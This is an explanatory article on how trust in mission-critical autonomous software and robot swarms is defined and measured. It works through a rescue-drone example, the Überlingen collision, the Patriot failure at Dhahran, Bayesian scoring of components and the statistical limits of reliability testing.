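# Measuring Trust in Mission-Critical Autonomous Software and Swarms

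## What a trust measure measures

A trust measure is a procedure for quantifying how much a person or machine should rely on another system, or already does. Engineers and psychologists have proposed many measures for autonomous software, which acts with little or no human supervision, and for groups of robots. These measures matter most when a task is mission-critical, meaning that failure ends the mission or causes serious harm.

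Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of a town, and a rescue service sends up 50 drones to look for survivors. The drones divide the ruins into squares. After twenty minutes, drone 17 reports that its square is clear. The other drones can then use their batteries to search elsewhere, but if the report is wrong, a survivor is left under a collapsed roof in a square that nobody will search again.

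The *trustor* is the one who must decide whether to rely on something, and the *trustee* is whatever the trustor may rely on: a robot, a program, a source of data or the whole group. There are several trustors here. The neighbouring drones receive the message and must either cross the square off or fly over it again. The operator will send the ground crew wherever the drones' map suggests. An engineer also relied on the software when signing it off some weeks earlier.

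The 50 drones form a *swarm* if they coordinate mainly by exchanging information locally, without one controller directing each of them. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, contrast swarms with centrally planned fleets, such as warehouse robots whose routes all come from one planner. The line between the two is not sharp, and they propose hybrids that follow a central plan while conditions allow and swarm when they do not. One of their examples is search and rescue, where part of the group may pass behind a building and lose contact with the base. Then no one has a complete picture to check drone 17's report against, so the nearby drones must judge it themselves. They may even have to judge the base, as in a case Zhou and Hunt describe where robots detect suspicious orders, reject the central controller and seek agreement among themselves.

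### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is the willingness of the trustor (here, the operator) to rely on the trustee (the drone) for a given task under risk. *Trustworthiness* is the extent to which the drone will actually do the task as required.

Other writers define these terms a little differently. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because she has no time to switch it on. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds no unified definition of trustworthiness in the literature, and uses the word for whether a group of autonomous systems makes correct statements about its surroundings. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama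 and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the result of an objective assessment against standards. The engineer who signed off the software was probably working from the standards, but Drone 17's neighbours need its statements to be correct.

People can trust a machine far more than its performance warrants. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study in which a guide robot led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. In some runs the robot first took its volunteer to the wrong room and drove in circles. In others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed people to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. Paul Robinette, who conducted the study, reported that all of the volunteers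 followed the robot, however badly it had guided them before. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question it, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. This is *overtrust*, or at least over-reliance, although some of the students may have guessed that the university would not put them in real danger.

The opposite mistake, *undertrust*, contributed to a mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an air traffic controller instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later its onboard system told the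 crew to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two warnings, killing all 71 people aboard.

The crew's undertrust began with their written procedures, so a questionnaire about the pilots' feelings would have missed its source. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions first and described the collision-avoidance system as an additional instrument. Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had trained in.

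*Calibration* is agreement between trust and how often the trustee in fact performs as required. A trust score, a number usually from 0 to 1 that estimates trustworthiness or states how much weight to give a trustee, can be well or badly calibrated in the same sense. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for people working with AI, turns the idea into a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

Let Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness at the same moment. The designer picks a threshold τ. If Δ is greater than τ, the person overtrusts the machine; if Δ is less than −τ, the person undertrusts it; otherwise, the person's trust counts as well calibrated. Suppose an operator's trust in drone 17 is 0.9, the drone's estimated trustworthiness is 0.6, and τ is 0.2. Then Δ is 0.3, so she overtrusts the drone. A riskier task calls for a smaller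 τ. The weak point is M, which is itself an estimate. If M is too high, an operator who trusts the machine too much can be classed as well calibrated.

The gap can also be small by luck. An operator who trusts every machine at 0.9 will be right about those whose trustworthiness happens to be 0.9. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter standard from research on automation, under which trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Attackers can interfere with that causal link. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on the security of autonomous software, lists misleading summaries and floods of alerts among the things they exploit to shift trust without changing the system.

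More trust is therefore not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and recommends a moderate-to-high range as a general aim. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for surveys of the public, but it is not quite calibration, because a system that fails half the time does not deserve moderate-to-high trust.

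### Trust in whom, for what, and when

*A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) adopts Azzedin and Maheswaran's definition of trust as a firm belief that an entity is competent "to act as expected". Under this definition, the belief is not a fixed value. It depends on the entity's behavior and holds only for a particular context and time. The question "How trustworthy is drone 17?" therefore can't be answered without specifying both.

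In *Integrating Trust into Grid Resource Management Systems*, Azzedin and Maheswaran study grids, which are pools of computers that belong to many organisations and run one another's jobs. They write the trust of x in y, at time t and in context c, as Γ(x, y, t, c). In their example of context, others trust a computer to store files but not to run programs. If we separate the task from its surroundings, a trust score is meaningful only if the trustor, trustee, task, context and time are all stated.

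The task matters because drone 17 may relay messages perfectly and still have a fogged camera. Where a job combines several activities, Azzedin and Maheswaran take the lowest of the separate trust levels, so a drone that flies and transmits well but sees badly gets the low rating for its vision. The context matters because a good record in clear air is weak evidence of how a drone will perform in smoke or on a crowded radio band. In May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour during a light show. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports that people have blamed radio interference, and a success rate from evenings without it would have been a poor guide to how the drones would perform that night.

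Time affects a trust measure in two ways. The trustee can change, as when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See list this as a case of misplaced trust in automation. Evidence also becomes less reliable with age, even when nothing is known to have changed, so Azzedin and Maheswaran let trust decay with the time since the two parties last dealt with each other.

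Trust depends on the trustor because two trustors may hold different evidence about the same drone. One may have flown beside it all morning, while the other knows only its *reputation*, which Azzedin and Maheswaran define as an expectation about behaviour based on other parties' observations. Trust also depends on direction, since a drone may have good reason to trust the base when the base has no good reason to trust the drone.

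### Three relations and the evidence for each

Researchers measure three relations and call each of them trust. In the rescue, these are the engineer's trust in the software, one drone's trust in another, and the operator's trust in the swarm.

An assessor, such as the engineer, works mostly before the mission, from tests and design records. DiLuoffo and Michalson describe the usual method as comparing a system's features with a set of guidelines. The evidence includes automated scans of the source code, checks on the program as it runs, and records of how the developers built it. In their survey, they found no set of metrics that covers a whole system. This method is harder to apply to swarms. Chance and colleagues point out that most standards assume engineers can fix the requirements completely in advance, an assumption unlikely to suit systems that adapt during operation by interacting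 with other agents. They argue for continuing the assessment while the system runs.

A drone deciding what to do with drone 17's message has other evidence. It can compare earlier reports with what later turned out to be there, and it can examine the radio signal, for instance to check whether the sender is at the position it reports. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023), a survey of security in networks of robots and vehicles, calls for each agent's controller to consider how trustworthy its peers are when choosing its own actions. Lee and See's "attitude" does not apply very well here. For a drone, willingness to rely is the weight its calculation gives drone 17's message relative to the others.

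An operator's trust is a psychological state, which researchers measure by questionnaire or by observing behaviour. In the questionnaire that Beltrão and colleagues study, people rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and the mean is the trust score. The behavioural measure is how often people accept the machine's advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on systems that explain their output to users, warns that reported and demonstrated trust can diverge, and recommends studying both over time.

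So the same label covers two quantities. The engineer's score and the drone's score estimate how trustworthy the trustee is. The operator's questionnaire measures how much she trusts the swarm, which may be a lot even when the swarm is poor. Averaging a 0.8 from the questionnaire with a 0.8 from the test laboratory would make no sense, because they measure different things.

### Why proof of identity is not enough

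Authentication checks that a sender is who it claims to be. Drone 17 might sign each message with a secret key, and the other drones would verify the signature before accepting the message. DiLuoffo and Michalson summarise the prevailing model of computer security as "authenticate first then authorize", meaning that the system grants a program access once it has proved its identity.

The signature on drone 17's message shows that the holder of drone 17's key sent it, but the report that the square is empty may still be false. The camera may be fogged, or an attacker may have taken over the drone and its key, in which case every false report will carry a valid signature. *Trusting agents for grid computing* makes the same point about certificates, the digital documents that set out access rights on a grid: they do not guarantee that a computer or its user is reliable. Gil and colleagues write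 that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". They argue that because these machines act in the physical world without a human in the loop, any judgement of their trustworthiness has to cover their behaviour and the algorithms that produce it.

Authentication still helps in measuring trust, because a record of drone 17's past reports is of little use if any device can transmit under its name.

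### Probabilities, priors and graphs

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how often something happens or how strongly to expect it. If drone 17's "clear" reports have a probability of 0.9 of being right, about 90 of every 100 such reports should be right under similar conditions. The number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A drone with no history and a drone that was right in 500 of 1,000 reports might both get 0.5, so some methods, such as subjective logic, record the uncertainty separately.

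A *prior* is the probability one assigns before new evidence arrives. It can greatly affect how likely a report is to be right. Suppose drone 17 overlooks one survivor in five and never raises a false alarm. On the outskirts, where one square in ten holds a survivor, 1,000 squares would include 100 with survivors. The drone would miss 20 of those and correctly report the 900 empty squares as clear, so 20 of its 920 "clear" reports, about 2 percent, would be wrong. Near the town centre, where half the squares hold a survivor, the same drone with the same error rates would miss 100 and correctly report 500 as clear, so about 17 percent of its "clear" reports would be wrong. A score for the drone itself also needs a prior, because the calculation needs a starting value and a new drone has no record to supply it.

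In a *network graph* of a swarm, each drone is a dot, or node, and a line, or edge, joins any two drones that can exchange messages. Fifty drones make 1,225 possible pairs. Trust has a direction, so if every drone keeps a trust score for every other, each pair needs two arrows instead of one line, making 2,450 arrows. For judging the inside of a single robot, DiLuoffo and Michalson favour a different kind of graph, the Bayesian network. Its nodes stand for uncertain facts, such as whether the camera works or whether the report is right, and its arrows show which probabilities depend on which.

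In the graph of messages, a path is a chain of edges along which information can travel. When part of the swarm flies out of range, the graph splits, as Zhou and Hunt expect it to in buildings and underground, and that part has no path back to the base. Often, though, a single link remains. If drone 17 is behind a ridge and only drone 31 can reach both it and the base, the operator who reads "clear" on her map is relying on drone 31 as well as drone 17.

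## Why mission-critical systems are said to need a trust measure, and which decision it serves

The operator who reads "clear" on her map has a decision to make, and so did the engineer who signed off the drones' software. The usual case for measuring trust starts from decisions like theirs and runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous system acts faster than people can check what it does.
2. Someone must still decide whether to field it, give it a task, use its data or exclude it.
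3. Each of those decisions needs a threshold, a point at which "no" turns into "yes".
4. A threshold needs a measure.

If all four statements hold, nobody can responsibly rely on such a system without a numerical measure of trust in it. The first two are mostly right. The other two are overstated, but a weaker version of each holds.

### Acting faster than people can check

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing on 16 September. Two days earlier, speakers at an Air Force conference discussed the same shortage of time in defending against drones. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the directed-energy weapons maker Epirus, said trust in the system is crucial when an attack leaves the crew only seconds.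 Before pressing the button, the officer in charge, who is afraid of running out of interceptors, has to believe that the new weapon will stop the drones. Hiatt expects people to start "in the loop" and eventually move outside it.

Hiatt's company sells such weapons, so he has an interest in crews trusting them. Colton Wood, the other panellist Barrett quotes, is also a company's technology chief, and neither man speaks for the Air Force.

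Operators can't always check slow systems either. The 50 rescue drones are slow, but if each one reports on one square every twenty minutes, the operator receives a report every 24 seconds. She can't study the pictures for every report, and she can't see behind the ridge at all.

But if a crew has four seconds, the people who chose the weapon, trained the crew and wrote its instructions have already made most of the decision, so a shortage of time doesn't show that anyone must measure trust during the action. Proposals for building trust in the US Air Force therefore concern preparation. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, calls simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and their uncrewed wingmen. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators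 will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. An article in the defence policy magazine War on the Rocks proposes a manual organised by mission instead of by aircraft, because an autonomous wingman's surprising move may save a pilot in one situation and cause a collision in another.

### Decisions with and without a threshold

Fielding a system, giving it a task, and expelling a drone from a swarm are all yes-or-no decisions. Each has a threshold at which the answer changes, even if no one has written it down.

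Not every decision needs a threshold. A neighbouring drone that receives drone 17's estimate of a survivor's position can average it with its own, giving drone 17's estimate a weight of 0.3 and its own 0.7. This calculation requires no cut-off, although it needs a number even more plainly than the engineer's decision does. Choosing which of two drones to send behind the ridge takes only a ranking.

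The step from threshold to measure is weaker still. The engineer could set a pass/fail test by hiding a dummy in the rubble 20 times and rejecting the software if the drone misses it once. She could also ask for a safety argument, a structured case that links evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, one of the standards that Chance and colleagues review, guides developers of fully automated vehicles in making this kind of argument. Either method can support a decision without producing a trust score. Choosing 20 trials instead of 5 or 500 still requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough, but that judgement need not be expressed as a number between 0 and 1 for the drone.

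A numerical measure of trust is worth producing in two situations. The first is when users of the same system face different stakes. An estimated failure rate lets each user apply their own threshold, whereas a pass certificate doesn't help someone whose losses from a failure would be ten times what the examiner assumed. The second is when a machine has to make the decision. A drone in flight can't evaluate a long written safety argument, so its program has to turn the evidence about neighbouring drones into quantities it can compare or combine.

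### What official rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The law and policy journal Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, so the 2023 edition was in force for at least the first half of the year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the order also puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department must now review it annually.

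The 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and realistic tests that include an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Such behaviour matters for swarms because their behaviour arises from many local exchanges. These requirements are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve formal development and three must approve fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms, the mission or the surroundings calls for a new review.

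The directive contains no trust score. It comes closest in a clause that makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The clause shows that the department wants numerical limits or something like them, but the directive sets none, so the reviewers must still judge how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive exempts from senior review some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. People have the least time to check in these situations, and that time pressure has led to the exemption, although the testing rules still apply. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the rescue drones.

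NSPM-11 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies. It defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is close to what trustworthiness means for drone 17. It also requires that people be accountable and that the chain of command stay intact, but it too does not require a score. Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, as summarized by the news site ExecutiveGov, calls for human judgment in some AI-enabled processes, especially high-risk ones. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026 would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

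In 2021 the NATO allies adopted principles of responsible use that commit them to testing and assurance throughout an application's life, to human responsibility, and to the ability to switch a system off. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST is voluntary. It recommends regular testing and clear roles for human oversight, accepts qualitative and quantitative methods, and lets users decide how much risk to tolerate. Neither document prescribes a numerical trust score.

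The idea that quantifying trust is fundamental therefore comes from researchers. Chance and colleagues hold that assessing autonomous systems will require standards and "suitable metrics" for judging trustworthiness objectively and comparing it across applications. That is a reasonable goal for people who want to compare systems, but it doesn't follow from any of these rules. Chance and colleagues also say that methods for assessing qualities such as fairness are much less mature than methods for checking whether software functions correctly.

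### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the air base there never engaged the missile. The GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

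The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software had to convert that count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer had to cut it off to fit its 24-bit registers. This lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After a hundred hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds.

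A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so a third of a second matters. The Patriot's radar looked for its target inside a *range gate*, the region of sky where the software expected the missile to be. After the system had run for 8 hours, the gate was off by 55 metres, or 20 percent. After about 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, or 50 percent, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate was off by 687 metres, five times the shift at which tracking failed.

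Relying on the Patriot made sense under the conditions it was designed for. Engineers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to be moved after a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept the batteries in one place and left them on.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. They assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

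Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

De Florio and Primiero (2018), in *A framework for trustworthiness assessment based on fidelity in cyber and physical domains*, treat the case as one of misplaced trust. They write that people knew about the drift and the remedy but not the limit beyond which the system would fail, and believed that no battery would reach it. They propose that software continually measure the gap between the world and its internal picture of it, compare that gap with a reference value, and act before it grows too large. Their prototype does this for a computer's processor load, a video player and a user's typing, not for a system like a missile battery.

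Army officials could have calculated the time limit at Dhahran from the Israeli data, without a new kind of software. The data showed a shift of 20 percent in 8 hours. Because the error grew in proportion to time and tracking failed at 50 percent, the limit was 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out. US commanders had also declined to attach data recorders to their own Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

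The case is good evidence that reliance needs a stated time limit and that someone should check whether the conditions that justify it still hold, but it is weaker evidence for a trust score. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the Scud within the gate, although it couldn't have guaranteed a hit. A trust score of 0.9 from tests lasting an hour or two could have made matters worse by giving authority to results that didn't cover the hundredth hour.

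### False precision

Critics can object that a trust score, as a single number, looks more exact than the evidence behind it. If drone 17 finds the dummy in 13 of 15 trials, its score is 0.87, but those trials are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.95. The second decimal place is therefore meaningless, and even the first is doubtful.

Combining different qualities into one score can also hide a serious weakness. Chance and colleagues sort the qualities of a trustworthy system into eight categories, including reliability, security and usability. A system that scored a perfect 1 in seven of them and 0 for security would average 0.875. Someone who saw only the average could put that system in charge of a mission that any competent attacker could take over. The average also depends on how much security counts compared with usability, which the final number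 doesn't show.

Supporters of a trust measure reply that people who refuse to state a number still make the judgement. An official who approves a weapon because she has sufficient confidence in it has set a threshold. If she doesn't state it, nobody can tell whether she used the same one last year, or whether a colleague would approve the same weapon. The message about "very long run times" also left its threshold unstated, so every battery commander could conclude that it referred to somebody else. "Twenty hours" would have been a rough extrapolation from one set of data, and a sceptic could have attacked it for that reason, but a commander could have compared it with the log.

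This reply seems right, but it only supports stating the judgement, which doesn't always mean reducing it to one number. An assessor can give a range, list the conditions and assess security separately from usability. The reply also assumes that somebody will later compare the stated figure with what happened. If nobody keeps those records, the figure is about as hard to check as the unstated judgement, but looks more scientific. The engineer needn't narrow the range if the decision would be the same at 0.6 as at 0.95, but she needs a threshold to know whether it would be.

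### Working out the threshold

Suppose that relying on a system brings a benefit B if it performs as required and a loss C if it fails, while refusing to rely on it brings neither. If p is the probability that it performs, the average gain from relying on it is

pB − (1 − p)C

Reliance pays when this is greater than zero, so when pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

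p > C / (C + B)

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the right-hand side is 9B/10B, so p must exceed 0.9. If the loss equals the benefit, p must exceed 0.5, and if the loss is 99 times the benefit, p must exceed 0.99.

Relying on drone 17's report means crossing the square off. B is the value of the flight time saved, and C is the loss if a survivor is lying there. In the earlier example, p was about 0.98 for a "clear" report on the outskirts and about 0.83 near the town centre, where survivors were more common. With a threshold of 0.9, the other drones should accept the report on the outskirts and fly over the square again near the centre. Because p is the probability that this particular report is right, a general score for the drone can't replace it.

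A loss-to-benefit ratio of nine to one undervalues a life, but the rescue service doesn't need an exact ratio. The condition can also be written as p/(1 − p) > C/B, which compares the odds of success with the ratio of loss to benefit. The odds that a report is right are 45 to 1 on the outskirts, from 900 right reports and 20 wrong ones, and 5 to 1 near the centre. The service only has to decide whether missing a survivor is more than 45 times as bad as wasting a flight. If it is, the drones should search both squares again.

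B and C are both measured against what would happen if the drones refused to rely on the report. A second flight would use battery power that could have been used to find someone elsewhere, which makes B larger. If the second flight would also overlook one survivor in five, refusing prevents only four-fifths of the loss, so C is smaller than the full loss. Directive 3000.09 also takes account of the harm from both acting and refusing to act. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which does not require never firing.

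The formula uses averages, which can be a poor guide when one failure ends the mission. If all 50 drones have the same camera fault, they may miss survivors in many squares on the same day. A service that can't tolerate that should set a stricter threshold than the formula gives. It should also set a stricter threshold, or collect more evidence, when p is little better than a guess.

Anyone choosing a scoring method should first be able to fill in the left-hand column below for their own system. The Patriot's threshold is a number of hours because its running time determined whether it could do its job.

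| To fill in | Drone 17's report on the outskirts | The Patriot battery at Dhahran |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor: who decides? | A neighbouring drone | The battery's commander |
| Trustee: what may they rely on? | Drone 17 | The weapons control computer |
| Task | Report whether the square holds a survivor | Track an incoming Scud |
| Conditions | Clear air, a working camera, survivors in one square in ten | A fixed site, the uncorrected software, targets at five times the speed of sound |
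| Time horizon | This flight | The time since the last restart |
| Threshold | p above 0.9, if C is nine times B | Less than 20 hours of running, with a margin |
| Cost of relying wrongly | A survivor left in a square that nobody searches again | A Scud that the battery never engages |
| Cost of refusing wrongly | A needless second flight | 60 to 90 seconds out of action |

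## Scoring software and its components before deployment

An engineer who knows she needs p above 0.9 still has to determine p. Before the drones fly, she can score their parts and combine the scores, run the software and count the hours it runs without failing, or estimate how confident she is in the written argument that the drones are fit for the job.

### Combining the scores of the parts

DiLuoffo and Michalson found no set of metrics in their survey that spans a whole system, and they propose building one from five layers. DiLuoffo's (2021) doctoral thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *Internal Cognitive Assurance Model for Autonomous Robotic Systems (ICAMARS)*, then gave each layer a formula.

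| Layer | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| System | Evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 5 | How rigorously a laboratory checked the design under the Common Criteria, an international security standard |
| Hardware | Design integrity | How closely a chip matches its reference design |
| Software | Impact score | How much harm an attacker could do through a weakness in the code |
| AI | Robustness distance | How much someone must alter an input before the model misreads it |
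| Supplier | Score card | The vendor's rating, from unsatisfactory to excellent |

DiLuoffo and Michalson argue that every layer should be covered, because a good score for one part is weak evidence about the parts around it. Green Hills, a software company, had its INTEGRITY kernel (the core of an operating system) rated above level 6 on the seven-level Common Criteria scale. According to DiLuoffo and Michalson, the evaluators left out the device drivers and application programs that a working robot also needs, as well as the hardware, through which the kernel's secrets might leak.

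But a combined score can hide a serious weakness, as the average of 0.875 did for a system with no security. DiLuoffo and Michalson take their hardware metric from Kimura, who compares a chip with its reference design on five criteria, scores each from 0 to 1 and adds the scores. One test chip inverted every bit of its output. It scored 0 for functional correctness and 0 for logical equivalence, but it used the right amount of power, had the right structure and switched its signals at the right rate, so its total was 2.99 out of 5, or 60 percent. If functional correctness had carried nine-tenths of the weight, the chip would have scored 7 percent.

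DiLuoffo and Michalson warn that when assessors pick features or weights ad hoc, even a detailed assessment may be "fundamentally qualitative". The 60 percent figure is an opinion about what matters in a chip, and equal weights would be no more neutral.

DiLuoffo's thesis has the same problem. Its score for the system layer multiplies the assurance level by the cost of certification, the time it takes, the damage an attack could do, the attacker's reward and the likelihood of an attack. For simplicity, DiLuoffo makes these factors rise together and fixes the likelihood at 1. His worked calculation also gives all five assurance levels the same value, 0.2, so their scores differ only because of the other factors. Taken literally, the formula gives a drone a higher trust score if its certification takes longer or costs more, or if its capture would do more damage. The score may rank designs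 by the effort that went into securing them, but it isn't the probability that a drone will do its job, and DiLuoffo distinguishes his model from a reliability study.

DiLuoffo combines the layers with a Bayesian network. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' states. A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows lead into it.

Suppose that drone 17's report depends on its camera, its detector (the program that looks for people in the pictures) and its satellite receiver, without which it may search the wrong square. They work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, and they fail independently. If all three work, the report is right with probability 0.99. If any of them has failed, it is right with probability 0.30, by luck. The full table has eight rows, and it would double with each further part, which is why DiLuoffo and Michalson limit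 the number of parents. The chance that all three work is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838

and the chance that the report is right is

0.838 × 0.99 + 0.162 × 0.30 = 0.878

The three component scores average 0.943. An engineer using a threshold of 0.9 would accept the drone based on this average, but not based on the network.

The network also works backwards. If a report turns out to be wrong, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the detector had failed:

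(0.10 × 0.70) / 0.122 = 0.57

For the camera the figure is 0.29 and for the receiver 0.11, so the engineer should look at the detector first.

Arrows matter most when parts share a cause of failure. Let the drone carry a second camera as a spare. If the two fail independently, both are out with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose they come from one production batch. Nine batches in ten are good, with 2 percent of cameras failing, and one in ten is bad, with 32 percent failing. Each camera taken alone still works 95 percent of the time, but both fail with probability 1.06 percent, four times as often as before. An arrow from the supplier to both cameras captures this, and a list of component scores does not. (The same batch may have supplied the whole swarm, which is worse.)

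All these results depend on the numbers in the tables. DiLuoffo illustrates the method with a sensor that may come from a disreputable manufacturer. When the sensor starts to work intermittently, the probability that its manufacturer is disreputable rises from 50 to about 69 percent. He says he chose the table's values at random for the example, and that in practice they should come from experts or good sources.

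His larger model covers a security robot, and he describes its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware, in the most detail. With seven strong security features switched on, the probability that the firmware reached the "high" level of assurance averaged 83.04 percent. In a sensitivity analysis of the same model, that probability ranged from 0.001 to 92.96 percent. An official who saw only the average would not know that some versions of the calculation put the probability near zero. A network like this can help engineers compare two designs or find the part that most needs attention. To compare its output with a threshold, they would need to fill its tables from failure data.

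### Hours without a failure

She could get such data by running the software. Programs fail when they receive inputs that their design handles wrongly, rather than by wearing out like motors. Because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures do too.

If the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Suppose it has just done so. The engineer can ask how high λ could be before this clean record would be a fluke with a chance of only one in twenty:

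e^(−λt) = 0.05

λt = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/t

If software runs for a time t without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/t, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 percent. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/t.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One drone | 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
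| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 2.5 days |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 25 days |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 6,800 years |

The figures in the last column are correct only if 50 drones gather evidence 50 times as fast as one, which they won't do if they all fly over the same field on the same sunny days.

For software that acts on demand, the engineer counts trials instead of hours. If all n trials succeed, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Her test with 20 hidden dummies therefore looks weaker. By the exact formula, a drone that finds all 20 might still miss up to 14 percent of survivors.

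The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, where it is the limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure condition per flying hour. The limit is less strict than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

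In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Testing until the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli also tested a popular way around the problem, the *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the rate at which testers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

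Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how long the next failure-free run will last. An observer with no prior knowledge, who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one. Its chance of completing a ten-hour mission without a failure is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 percent, which may be high enough for a rescue drone but is far too low for an airliner.

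Other evidence helps less than one might hope. Suppose all ten programs that a company has produced with its method were sufficiently reliable. By a similar calculation, the chance that the eleventh will be as good is 11/12. Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem either. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one team of programmers tend to be hard for another.

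Regulators have mostly worked around this limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never let an assessor assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so the plant needs separate protection as well. Guidance for airliners set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters didn't trust any method of estimating them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

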